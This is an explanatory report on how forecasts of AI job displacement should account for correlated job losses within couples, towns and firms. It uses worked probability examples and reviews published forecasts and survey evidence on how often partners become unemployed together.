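# Correlated job losses in forecasts of AI displacement: households, regions and firms

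## Why it matters whether jobs are lost together

Forecasts of AI displacement estimate how many people will lose their jobs as AI takes over their work. Displaced workers are those who lose a job because their employer no longer needs their work, not those who quit or are dismissed for misconduct. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Worker Displacement* (2026), counts people aged 20 or over who lost a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or the employer abolished their position or shift. It does not ask whether AI was the reason. It found that 7.4 million Americans lost jobs for these reasons between January 2023 and December 2025, up from 6.3 million in the 2021–23 survey period.

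Most forecasts of AI's economic effects are national totals or averages. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. In one of their scenarios, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that scenario, the experts expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, due to AI. This total doesn't show who would lose the jobs or when. Ten million losses would do far more damage if they hit both partners in a couple, hit most of the employers in a town, or came within two or three years than if they were spread across ten million households over 25 years.

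### Two workers

Suppose two workers each have a 5% chance of losing their job within a year. The usual shortcut is to assume independence, meaning that one worker's job loss does not change the other's chance of losing theirs. The chance that both lose their jobs is then 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

Now suppose the losses tend to coincide. The event correlation measures how strongly two yes-or-no outcomes go together, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that both always happen or neither does. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, give the formula for two bonds that may default, and it carries over to two workers unchanged. If each has probability p, then

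event correlation = (chance of both − p²) / (p × (1 − p)).

Turned round, the chance of both is p² plus the correlation times p(1 − p). With p at 5% and an event correlation of 0.2, that is 0.25% + 0.95%, or 1.2%. (The 0.2 is a round number chosen for the arithmetic. What real couples' records show is a separate matter.)

| Within a year | Independent | Event correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loses a job | 90.25% | 91.2% |
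| Exactly one does | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| Both do | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Expected number of jobs lost | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Across a million couples in which each partner has a 5% risk of losing their job, 100,000 jobs are lost whether or not the losses are correlated. If the losses are independent, 2,500 couples lose both jobs and 95,000 lose one. With the correlation, 12,000 couples lose both and 76,000 lose one. When one partner loses their job, the other's risk is still 5% under independence but 24% with the correlation.

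An event correlation that looks negligible can matter a good deal when the event is rare. If two people each have a 5% risk of losing their job, a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the chance that both do, compared with independent losses. At a 1% risk, the same correlation multiplies that chance by about six. When two people face different risks, their event correlation cannot reach 1, because the person at higher risk will sometimes lose a job alone. For a worker at 5% married to one at 20%, the maximum is about 0.46. In *Portfolio Allocation to Corporate Bonds with Correlated Defaults*, two companies with default probabilities of 0.1% and 1% reach a correlation of only about a third, even though the safer one never defaults without the other.

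Many models use the latent correlation, which is the correlation between the unseen continuous risks that a model places behind the yes-or-no outcomes. It is always larger than the event correlation, which is the correlation between the outcomes themselves. If the hidden risks are normally distributed, a latent correlation of 0.2 between two workers who each have a 5% chance of losing their job corresponds to an event correlation of only about 0.06. A forecaster who takes a "correlation of 0.2" from a published model without checking which kind it is can be wrong by a factor of three.

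### Sums and thresholds

The bottom row of the table holds generally, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not its parts are correlated. Correlation therefore doesn't change expected job losses, expected claims for unemployment benefit or, provided each worker's benefit depends only on that worker, the expected cost of those claims. A forecaster who wants only these figures can treat workers as independent.

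Correlation between job losses matters when an outcome depends on crossing a threshold. A two-earner household loses all its wages only when both partners are out of work, and a benefit fund runs short only when claims exceed its reserves. How often either happens depends on how many jobs are lost together, as well as on the average number lost. If a couple qualifies for means-tested support only when both partners are out of work, expected spending on that support also rises with the correlation between their job losses.

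Coval and colleagues worked through the same distinction for finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled risky bonds and sold claims on the pool in order of priority. Junior claims absorbed losses first, and senior claims paid out in full unless losses passed a set level. In their simulation of pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, the correlation between defaults did not affect the expected payoff of the whole pool, but a higher correlation moved risk from the junior claims to the senior ones. Small errors in estimated correlation and default risk were enough to turn some securities that looked almost perfectly safe into poor ones.

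A government that backs an unemployment fund has much the same exposure as the holder of a senior claim. It pays nothing extra in ordinary years and a great deal in the rare bad one.

Correlation makes it less likely that a couple loses at least one job, but more likely that they lose both. In the two-worker table, the chance of at least one loss falls from 9.75% to 8.8%. Coval and colleagues give a similar example with two bonds that each have a 10% risk of default. If the bonds are independent, the chance that at least one defaults is 19% and the chance that both do is 1%. If they are perfectly correlated, both chances are 10%. Linked risks would therefore leave a couple slightly better off if they could not keep up their mortgage on either wage alone, and worse off if they could manage on one. Which case is common depends on how much slack households have in their budgets, which the correlation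 does not measure.

### A million coins

If a million people each toss a coin, the number of heads will almost always be within 1,500 of 500,000. Each toss is unpredictable, but the random variations largely cancel out. If a single toss decides the result for everyone, the expected number of heads is still 500,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million.

If a million workers each face a 5% risk of losing their job next year, independently of one another, the expected number of losses is 50,000 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is about 218. A forecaster who assumes independence is therefore claiming, perhaps without noticing, to know next year's total to within about one percent, which is more precise than any labour market forecast can be.

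A forecast that treats job losses as independent understates the uncertainty in the total if a common factor raises or lowers many workers' risk together. The pace at which employers adopt AI is the obvious candidate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that adoption proceeds at an ordinary pace and each worker's risk is 3%, and a 10% chance that it surges and the risk is 23%. The average risk is 5%, so the expected total among a million workers is 50,000. But the actual total will be close to either 30,000 or 230,000.

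The difference is largest in the tail, the rare, bad outcomes. The 99th percentile, the level that total job losses exceed in one case out of a hundred, is about 50,500 if workers lose their jobs independently and about 230,500 with the possible surge. Yet the event correlation between any two workers in this example is only about 0.08, and a couple's chance of losing both jobs rises from 0.25% to 0.61%, which few households would notice.

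This gap between the couple and the crowd follows from a short formula. For n workers with risk p and an average event correlation ρ between pairs, the variance of the total (the square of the standard deviation) is

n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

An event correlation of 0.01 raises a couple's chance of a double loss only from 0.25% to 0.30%, but for a million workers it makes the standard deviation of total job losses about 100 times larger than independence implies. A finding of weak correlation can therefore be reassuring for households but not for a national budget. The effect is already visible in a single workplace. *Graphical models for correlated defaults* (2008) compares 125 firms, each with a 5% chance of default, at event correlations from 0.01 to 0.07, and very large numbers of defaults become more likely as the correlation rises. For 125 employees with the same 5% chance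 of losing their jobs, the expected number of losses would be about six at any correlation, but the standard deviation would be 7.6 at a correlation of 0.07, compared with 2.4 under independence.

Investors have long faced this problem. In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), Markowitz rejected the idea that the law of large numbers would make a well-spread portfolio safe, because the returns on securities are "too intercorrelated". He wrote in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976) that when securities tend strongly to move together, a portfolio's returns still vary widely, however many holdings it has. Bank regulators built the same reasoning into their rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that in a large pool of small loans, the risks specific to each borrower tend to cancel out while the shared risks remain.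 The Committee's formula combines all the shared risks into one factor and sets capital by a level of loss that banks should exceed in only one year in a thousand.

In *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011), replacing independence with a single common factor makes unusually small total losses more likely, as well as unusually large ones. In the example above, losses fall below the forecast in nine years out of ten, so a critic could reasonably conclude that the forecast was too gloomy. Observing a million workers for one year provides a great deal of evidence about individual risk but only one draw of the common factor.

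Lee (2026) argues in *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, that tail risks matter. A 10% chance that an occupation contracts for college graduates has very different policy implications from a small average change, even though the two could have the same expected value.

### Where losses cluster

Losses can cluster at three levels, and each has a familiar form.

- **Household.** Two people meet while training at an insurance company, marry, and both still process claims there when the company automates the work.
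- **Region.** A town lives off its call centres, and within a year several of them need half the staff. The cafés and letting agents nearby then lose trade too.
- **Firm.** A software company closes its customer support department, and sixty people who sat in the same room are looking for similar jobs in the same week.

Workers at the same firm commonly lose their jobs together. Of the 3.3 million Americans displaced in 2023–25 from jobs they had held for at least three years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 32.6% lost them because a plant or company closed or moved, which seldom affects only one person. Another 44.4% lost them because their employer abolished their position or shift, but the survey does not distinguish between cutting one job and cutting a whole department.

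The evidence for regions is weaker. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that an occupation's unemployment risk within a US state moves with the state's overall unemployment rate, though not always. Losses can also cluster across firms in the same industry. In *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years*, James (2026) reported nearly 40,000 job cuts in the US technology sector in May 2026, more than in any other sector, when AI was the reason employers cited most often. But technology also led in hiring that month, so the cuts overstate the net loss, and the reason an employer gives for cuts is weak evidence of the actual reason.

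Some of this clustering would occur even without a shared shock. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, projects that about 6% of US jobs are vulnerable to displacement over the next two to five years, but 18% in the information industry and 16% in finance and insurance. If those shares were probabilities, a couple who both worked in information would have a 3.2% chance of losing both jobs even if their losses were independent, nine times the chance implied by the national average. A forecaster who gives everyone the average risk will find that partners lose their jobs together more often than expected, because partners often do similar work. Better individual probabilities would fix that part of the problem. The rest comes from shared influences that nobody can predict for each worker, and a forecast can represent it only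 with a correlation.

A forecaster first defines the outcome clearly and estimates each worker's probability of displacement. The next step is to measure how often partners lose their jobs together, how concentrated exposed work is in particular places, and how job losses coincide within and across firms. These correlations overlap. When an insurance company automates its claims office, one decision affects a couple, a town and a workforce, and a forecaster who adds the three correlations together will count it three times. A single model therefore has to combine them, using common factors for the influences that workers share. The forecaster can then use the model to estimate how many households fall into severe hardship and how far public budgets could fall short, and check the whole forecast against past episodes of mass job loss and new data as they arrive.

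## Setting the outcome and each worker's chance of displacement

A correlation between job losses means little unless the forecaster defines what counts as a loss and over what period. Published forecasts of AI displacement differ on both, so their headline percentages look more comparable than they are. Lee argues that anyone predicting AI's effects on work should specify the outcome, the level of aggregation (a worker, an occupation, a country) and the time horizon. For displacement, specifying the outcome means deciding whether to subtract new jobs, whether a vacancy that never opens counts as a loss, and whether to count people, jobs or hours.

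### What to count

In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026), the bank's economist Joseph Briggs expected AI to displace 6–7% of US workers over a ten-year transition. Digital Planet projected about 6% over two to five years. If displacement is spread evenly, Briggs's forecast comes to 0.6–0.7% of workers a year and Digital Planet's to 1.2–3%, roughly two to five times as many.

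The period matters even more for double losses. Suppose each partner in a couple has a 9% chance of losing a job to AI over ten years, spread evenly, and the two losses are independent. The chance that both lose a job during the decade is 0.81%, but the chance that both lose one in the same year is only 0.08%. If the same 9% fell within two years, the chance of both losing a job in the same year would be 0.4%, five times as high, with nothing else linking the partners. Briggs similarly expects unemployment to rise by 0.6 percentage points if the transition takes a decade and by much more if the losses come early. Forecasters interested in hardship therefore do best to estimate the chance of displacement separately for each year ahead.

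The next decision is whether to count gross losses or losses net of new jobs. By early July, when it appeared in the OECD's *Goldman Sachs Economist Warns AI May Displace 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), Briggs had raised the estimate to 9% of workers, or 15 million people. Briggs explained on a Goldman Sachs podcast that this is a gross figure. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, and Briggs thinks that creating jobs 5% faster would be enough to reabsorb everyone whom AI displaces. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade, so the forecast's net loss is roughly zero.

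The 10 million jobs in the survey by Karger and colleagues are a net figure, because they come from a fall in the share of adults in the labour force. Briggs's total includes workers who lose a job to AI and find another, but the survey's figure does not. Household hardship depends on gross losses and on how long people stay out of work, since a worker who finds a job in another state next year still has to pay rent this month. Income tax receipts depend more on the net figure.

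### Layoffs and missing vacancies

The largest measured effect of AI on jobs so far has come mainly through hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The data cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, with occupations sorted into five groups by AI exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

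The 19% gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and hardly at all because more of them left or lost their jobs, so it isn't a displacement rate. Someone who was never hired hasn't been displaced, though they may be just as badly off.

Whether an employer cuts jobs through layoffs or by not replacing people who leave depends largely on the speed of the cut. Suppose eight people voluntarily leave a department of 100 each year. If AI reduces the staff needed to 80 over five years, the employer can replace half of the 40 who leave and displace nobody. If the need falls to 80 within one year, eight leave and the employer has to lay off twelve. Slow adoption can therefore cause almost no displacement for years, while a surge can cause a lot of it in many firms at once. Fewer people probably also quit during a surge, because they are less willing to leave a job when few other firms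 are hiring, so more of the cut has to come from layoffs.

The last decision is which unit to use, because a reader could quote three different figures from what is essentially one forecast. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Briggs and a colleague, Sarah Dong, estimated that AI could automate 25% of US work hours and expected it to raise labour productivity by 15%. Briggs now converts that 15% into 9% of workers displaced.

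Digital Planet's projection that 55% of computer programmers' jobs are vulnerable describes how far the occupation might shrink, not an experienced programmer's chance of being laid off. Part of the shrinkage would come from retirements and unfilled vacancies, and the payroll data suggest that most of it falls on people trying to enter the occupation. To study couples, a forecaster has to convert the occupation's rate into a probability for each person, based at least on age.

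### Why an exposure score is not a probability

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do, or for which people already use it. Although it runs from 0 to 1, like a probability, it is not a worker's chance of losing their job. In Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology*, the average exposure score for workers in Abilene, Texas, is 0.50, but Digital Planet does not expect half of Abilene's workers to lose their jobs to AI in the next few years.

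Earlier forecasts show how the shortcut can fail. In 2017, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that about 47% of US jobs were in occupations with a more than 70% probability of computerisation. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared those scores with what happened to US occupations between 2019 and 2024. Occupations at high or moderate risk had weaker employment than low-risk ones, so the scores were of some use for ranking occupations. But occupations that score highly on a newer measure, based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, grew overall in both employment and wages. Most firms had done little with AI by 2024, so these results are better evidence about the scores than about the next five years.

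Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to bring exposure closer to actual displacement risk with a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task as covered only if a language model could in theory at least double the speed of the work and people already use Claude for it at work often enough. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a worker gets half. Anthropic then averages coverage across an occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each takes. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covers 33%. Coverage is 75% for computer programmers and zero for 30% of workers. The measure misses work done with other companies' models, except where Claude's users do the same things.

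Even 75% coverage provides little direct evidence about layoffs. Anthropic compared its coverage scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections for 2024–34 and found that projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of coverage. On that relationship, programmers' jobs, with 75% coverage, would grow 4.5 points less over the decade than jobs with no coverage. Official projections may well understate AI's effect, but the gap between 75 and 4.5 suggests that a lot has to happen before exposure leads to a lost job.

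The choice of score also affects which couples and towns appear to be at risk, even before the forecaster makes any assumption about layoffs. According to a Brookings Institution review of the research, several clerical occupations rank high on how much of their work AI could do but low on how much their workers use it.

A forecaster needs at least four more estimates to turn exposure into a probability of displacement: how many employers adopt AI within the period, how far it replaces workers rather than helping them, how demand for the work responds, and how much of any cut employers can make without layoffs. Suppose AI could do 60% of an occupation's work, half of employers adopt it within five years, and it replaces labour in half of the tasks they use it for. The labour needed for the same output then falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. If cheaper output raises demand by 8%, the occupation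 needs 0.85 × 1.08, or about 92%, of its original staff. If normal turnover covers half of the cut, about 4% of workers are displaced.

If adoption and replacement both rise from 50% to 80%, while demand growth and turnover stay the same, the occupation needs only about 67% of its staff, and 29% of workers are displaced. The exposure score is still 60%. These inputs are invented, but the sevenfold difference is typical when a small probability is the product of several uncertain numbers. Adoption and replacement are also likely to rise together, since better AI encourages both, so multiplying their separate averages would understate the result.

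Demand can even turn an expected job loss into a gain. On the Goldman Sachs podcast, Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, gave the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of the job, knowing the streets, so many more people could do it. Pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers automated the least expert part of proofreading, and the number of proofreaders fell while their pay rose. Automating a given share of an occupation's tasks can therefore lead to more workers or fewer, depending on which tasks are automated.

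### What the employment data show so far

The economy as a whole shows no sign of mass displacement by AI. In the ADP payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 4%. The data do show an employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs, but the researchers do not claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they control for education, part of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. AI remains a plausible cause because the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

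Workers expect far worse. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers saw a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within one year. Answers to the generative AI question varied widely. Among workers who do not use AI at work, 53% put their risk below 5%, while a tenth of those who do use it put their risk above 50%.

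Hartley and colleagues then checked whether job postings had fallen, or moves out of work had risen, in more exposed occupations as generative AI spread. Postings had fallen slightly and moves out of work had risen slightly, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the estimates are precise enough to rule out displacement close to the large scale discussed in public debate.

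Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, but it estimates that its method could only detect a rise of about one percentage point or more. A quarter of the US workforce is about 40 million people, so about 400,000 could have become unemployed because of AI without being detected. Briggs estimates that AI currently reduces US job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, or at most 180,000 a year, which is less than half of that 400,000.

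Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked whether employment data could exclude the extreme case in which employers turned every hour saved by generative AI into lower employment. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1–6.3% of their work hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4–2.2% of their hours. In the main comparison, the extreme case corresponds to a response of 0.36 per unit of AI time, on a logarithmic scale, and the data allow anything up to 0.39, so they don't exclude it. A second comparison doesn't exclude it either, since the extreme case is 0.35 and the data allow up to 0.45. These limits assume, among other things, that all occupations respond to AI in the same way, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results.

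The two findings are compatible. If firms had turned all the time saved into lower employment, they would have cut around two to four million jobs, and they could have done much of that by leaving vacancies unfilled. The data don't show how employment will respond when people use AI much more. If AI time rose to 25% of work hours and the response stayed within Meng and Chen's main limit, employment could be anywhere from unchanged to about 9% lower.

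The available figures span two orders of magnitude when converted to a yearly basis. The conversions below assume that losses are spread evenly over each period and that the workforce is 167 million, as implied by Briggs's figures of 9% and 15 million.

| Figure | What it counts | Rough share of workers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, current drag from AI | Lost job growth, net | 0.1% |
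| Daron Acemoglu of MIT, on the Goldman Sachs podcast: under 2–4% within five years | Jobs lost, net | Under 0.4–0.8% |
| Goldman Sachs: 9% over ten years | Workers displaced, gross | 0.9% |
| Digital Planet: 6% over two to five years | Jobs vulnerable, gross | 1.2–3% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: 7.4 million in 2023–25 | Workers displaced for any reason | 1.5% |
| Hartley and colleagues: 20% over two years | Workers' own expectation | 10–11% |

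For a forecast that starts now, the first row is the best guide to current conditions, and the third and fourth are reasonable central guesses for the next few years. The last row is useful mainly as evidence of what people fear, since fear can affect their spending even if the job losses never happen.

The employment studies compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they leave out anything that affects both groups equally. Anthropic acknowledges that if unemployment rose for all workers in parallel, it would not attribute the rise to AI. This limitation matters especially for correlated losses, because if AI caused a general downturn, the comparisons would miss most of it.

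Adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm helps isolate AI's effect on exposed occupations, but a forecaster of joint losses wants to keep those shocks. Earlier versions of the payroll study made this adjustment and put the gap for young workers at 13% and then 16%. The current 19% is unadjusted, so the rise from 13% overstates how fast the gap has grown. Measured the same way as the current figure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. The main sample also includes only firms that survived the whole period, so it leaves out closures, in which whole workforces lose their jobs together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the pattern holds when they let firms enter and leave the data.

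### How published forecasts handle uncertainty

Digital Planet analysed 151 million jobs and estimates that 9.3 million (6.2%) are vulnerable in its central case, 2.7 million (1.8%) if adoption is slow and 19.5 million (12.9%) if it is fast. It describes these results as scenarios, "not a forecast", and does not assign them probabilities.

The range comes from a single parameter, the distance that tasks move along an S-shaped automation curve. Digital Planet uses data on Claude and Copilot conversations to rank tasks by how much people automate them, and assumes that the most vulnerable tasks are already 25% automated. It then moves every task five units along the curve, which takes a task that is 1% automated to 60% and one that is 10% automated to 94%. With a move of three units, the task at 1% would have reached only 17%. A formula that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson fitted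 to past decades converts the lost tasks into lost jobs. The method has no rule for converting the distance into years, so the "two to five years" is a separate judgement.

Digital Planet doesn't model households. For each place, it multiplies a national loss rate for each occupation by local employment and adds up the results. This is a sound way to estimate an average, but it gives a town's figure no uncertainty of its own. Within a scenario, one town's employers can't do worse than expected, and from one scenario to the next, losses rise in every occupation in every town at once. Digital Planet identifies 33 occupations, employing 4.9 million people, in which projected losses go from under 10% to over 40% depending on the scenario. Because the same scenario setting drives all 33, their losses would rise and fall together.

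Briggs's forecast for Goldman Sachs multiplies a 15% rise in productivity by a historical estimate that each 1% rise displaces roughly 0.6% of workers. It doesn't add up losses by occupation. Digital Planet quotes a range of 3–14% around the bank's earlier estimate of 6–7%. These figures are national averages and don't show how losses would coincide across regions or couples. The central estimate rose by two to three percentage points, or about four million workers, between March and July. The productivity assumption was 15% in both January and the summer, so the change presumably came from the conversion from productivity to displacement, which is one number applied to the whole workforce.

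The survey by Karger and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026, has the most careful treatment of uncertainty. Its 69 economists gave an average probability of 14% to the scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. AI has moved quickly since they answered, so a forecaster using that figure today should probably raise it. Under that scenario, their median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was 55%, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61%. At 2.76 million people per percentage point, that range spans about 43 million people. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the 2030 range as 54.7% to 62.3%. These are again ranges for a national rate, which also depends on ageing, and they do not measure displacement itself.

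The survey's median forecasts for 2050 differ by only about four points between the slow and rapid scenarios, far less than the range within the rapid one. Only 5.2% of the variance lies between scenarios, according to a summary of the results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The experts disagree mostly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, so a model whose only common factor is the speed of AI progress would leave out most of their uncertainty.

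### Doubt about the average is shared

Uncertainty about whether 2% or 13% of workers will lose their jobs is a common factor, just as a surge in adoption would be. It makes any two workers' losses correlated in the forecast, even if the workers are unconnected and in different industries.

The size of the correlation follows from the definition of event correlation. Let the unknown rate be p, with mean m and variance v. If two workers' losses are independent once the rate is known, the chance that both lose their jobs is the average of p², which equals m² + v. Subtracting m² and dividing by m(1 − m) gives

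event correlation = v / (m × (1 − m)).

Digital Planet's scenarios don't come with probabilities, but a forecaster can supply them. Suppose the central case has a 50% chance and the slow and fast cases 25% each. The average displacement rate is then about 6.8%, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the event correlation between any two workers is 0.025. The chance that both partners in a couple lose their jobs is 0.61%, compared with 0.46% if their risks were independent. The standard deviation of total national losses is about 6 million jobs, compared with about 3,000 if each of the 151 million workers had an independent 6.8% risk.

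Forecasters can easily miss this source of correlation because it comes from uncertainty about the method rather than about any event. If Digital Planet's starting assumption of 25% is too high, it is too high for programmers and accountants alike. The same goes for Briggs's conversion from productivity to displacement. Adding more occupations to the calculation doesn't average out such errors, because they affect every occupation.

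This correlation comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the national rate, so it can shrink as evidence arrives. A few years of data that narrowed the estimated rate to around 6% would remove most of it without changing anything about the workers. Historical records of couples also mostly lack this correlation, because the national rate had a single value in any past year. A researcher comparing couples within one year measures only the extra tendency of partners to lose their jobs together.

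## Measuring how often partners lose their jobs together

Partners lose their jobs together more often than they would by chance, largely because their jobs have things in common. Two people who do the same work for the same employer face most of the same threats to their jobs, while a nurse and a bricklayer share little beyond the state of the local economy. Census records show how common each kind of couple is, and surveys that follow households over time show how often both partners are out of work.

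### How alike partners' jobs are

*Coworking couples and the similar jobs of dual-earner households* (Hyatt, 2019) gives the most detailed US figures. Hyatt linked the long form of the 2000 census, which covered one person in six, to the records that employers file for unemployment insurance. Among working-age couples in which both partners had jobs, 4.5% shared a detailed occupation and 12.8% shared one of 23 broad occupation groups, such as sales or management. Between 11% and 13% worked for the same firm, mostly at the same workplace.

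These shares are well above chance. In these couples, 3.7 million shared a broad occupation, compared with 1.6 million if the same men and women had paired up at random. Living in the same place explains little of the difference. When Hyatt randomly matched people with someone else's partner from the same census block, about 1% of the resulting pairs shared a detailed occupation, compared with 5.7% of the real couples in that sample. A forecaster can therefore treat most of the similarity between partners' occupations as separate from the clustering of jobs by town.

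In the linked records, 3.4 million couples worked in the same broad industry, 1.3 million more than random pairing would produce. The 1.6 million couples who shared a workplace are enough to account for the whole excess. Hyatt concludes that partners who look alike in survey data are mostly exposed to the fortunes of one firm, which are usually more volatile than those of an industry.

Denmark looks similar in *Income Dynamics of Couples* (Busch, Madera and Groes, 2023), which used tax and social security records for the whole population from 1991 to 2018.

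| What partners share | United States, 2000 | Denmark, 1991–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed occupation | 4.5% | – |
| Broad occupation | 12.8% (23 groups) | 16% (26 groups) |
| Broad industry or sector | 21.4% | 24% |
| Employer | 11–13% | 11% |

Couples could share an occupation because people prefer partners who do similar work, or because those are the people they meet. Mansour and McKinnish, in *Same-Occupation Spouses*, tested the two explanations using 2008 to 2015 survey data on recently married Americans aged 25 to 45. Husbands from the same occupation as their wives earned relatively less in occupations with many men. If women preferred such husbands, the opposite should hold, because women in occupations with few men would have to accept lower earners to get one. The result fits the explanation based on whom people meet, if searching outside one's occupation takes effort and women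 do it only for a better-paid match. The pattern was clearest in occupations where people talk to colleagues a lot.

Couples who share an employer were usually together before they became colleagues. Hyatt compared couples' jobs and addresses in 1999, 2000 and 2001 and found that, among couples who had newly come to share an employer, about ten were together first for every one who were colleagues first. People seem to meet through their training or occupation, and then one of them gets the other a job. Some of the correlation between partners' job losses therefore results from a choice the couple made together, often for good reasons.

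The census figures are 25 years old. According to Hamilton (2021), in *Professional couples are on the rise, but it's not increasing income inequality*, research led by the sociologist Christine Schwartz found that Americans' tendency to marry people with similar jobs had changed little in 50 years. But the supply of partners had changed, above all the number of women in professional jobs, so many more couples now consist of two professionals. Hyatt's ratios of actual to random matching are therefore probably still usable, but a forecaster should apply them to today's mix of occupations.

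### How often both become unemployed

The standard source on joint unemployment is Shore and Sinai (2010), *Commitment, Risk, and Consumption*. They used a US survey that interviewed the same households from April 1996 to March 2000. For each month when both spouses had jobs, they recorded whether either became unemployed in the following twelve months. They estimated the event correlation separately for couples who worked in the same occupation, out of 463 detailed categories, and couples who didn't.

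Their formula for the chance that both become unemployed allows the spouses to have different risks:

P(both) = pq + r × √(pq(1 − p)(1 − q)).

Here p is the husband's chance of unemployment, q is the wife's and r is the event correlation. The first term is the chance that both are unemployed if their risks are independent. The second term corrects for correlation, and when p and q are equal it reduces to r × p(1 − p), as in the two-bond formula.

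| Within twelve months | Different occupations | Same occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Husband becomes unemployed (p) | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Wife becomes unemployed (q) | 12.6% | 11.0% |
| Event correlation (r) | 0.051 | 0.215 |
| Both, if independent (pq) | 0.95% | 0.59% |
| Both, as estimated | 1.4% | 2.1% |

For couples in different occupations, the square root is 8.7%, so the correction is 0.051 × 8.7%, or 0.45%, and the total is 1.4%. For couples in the same occupation, the correction is 0.215 × 7.1%, or 1.5%, and the total is 2.1%. Assuming independence therefore understates joint unemployment by a factor of about 1.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second. When a husband becomes unemployed, his wife's risk of unemployment rises from 12.6% to about 19% if they work in different occupations, and from 11% to about 39% if they work in the same one.

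Comparing 2.1% with 1.4% understates the importance of a shared occupation, because the same-occupation couples had safer jobs. If they had faced the other group's risks of 7.5% and 12.6%, with a correlation of 0.215, their joint unemployment would have been 2.8%. The event correlation of 0.2 in the two-worker table is therefore realistic for couples who share an occupation but about four times too high for other couples.

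These estimates have several limits when applied to AI displacement. Shore and Sinai measured unemployment, which includes short spells and people who quit and then looked for work, although they report similar results for layoffs. Their data come from a long boom and include no downturn like that of 2009. The same-occupation estimate of 0.215 rests on 5,481 monthly observations, many from the same couples, and has a standard error of 0.023, so the plausible range is roughly 0.17 to 0.26. Displacement is also rarer than unemployment, and correlations between events generally shrink as the events get rarer. Using 0.215 in the formula with a 1% risk of displacement will therefore probably overstate the chance that both partners lose their jobs. It is better to convert it to a latent correlation first.

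Another difficulty is that couples who share an occupation often share an employer. Hyatt found that 46.6% of couples in the same detailed occupation also shared a workplace. About four-fifths of the couples who shared a workplace had different occupations, so they fall into Shore and Sinai's different-occupation group. Based on Hyatt's figures, they make up about 9% of that group.

These shares can be used to estimate how much of the correlation the employer could explain. Suppose, as an extreme case, that only a shared workplace mattered, and let x be the event correlation for couples who share one and y the correlation for all other couples. Then 0.47x + 0.53y = 0.215 and 0.09x + 0.91y = 0.051, which gives an x of about 0.45 and a y of about 0.01. But an x of 0.45 would mean that when a husband lost his job, a wife at the same workplace lost hers nearly two times in three. That seems too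 often, since most layoffs affect only part of a workforce, so occupation or industry presumably matters as well. Still, a good part of what looks like shared occupational risk could come from couples sharing a workplace.

Two partners who process claims at rival insurers lose their jobs to AI together only if both insurers automate in the same year, whereas if they work for the same insurer, its decision to automate is enough.

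Shore and Sinai found that when one spouse became unemployed, the couple's chance of moving house within a year rose by 2.7 percentage points. When both did, it rose by a further 6.3 points, although this estimate is much less precise. Only 4.3% of two-earner couples who own their home move in a normal year.

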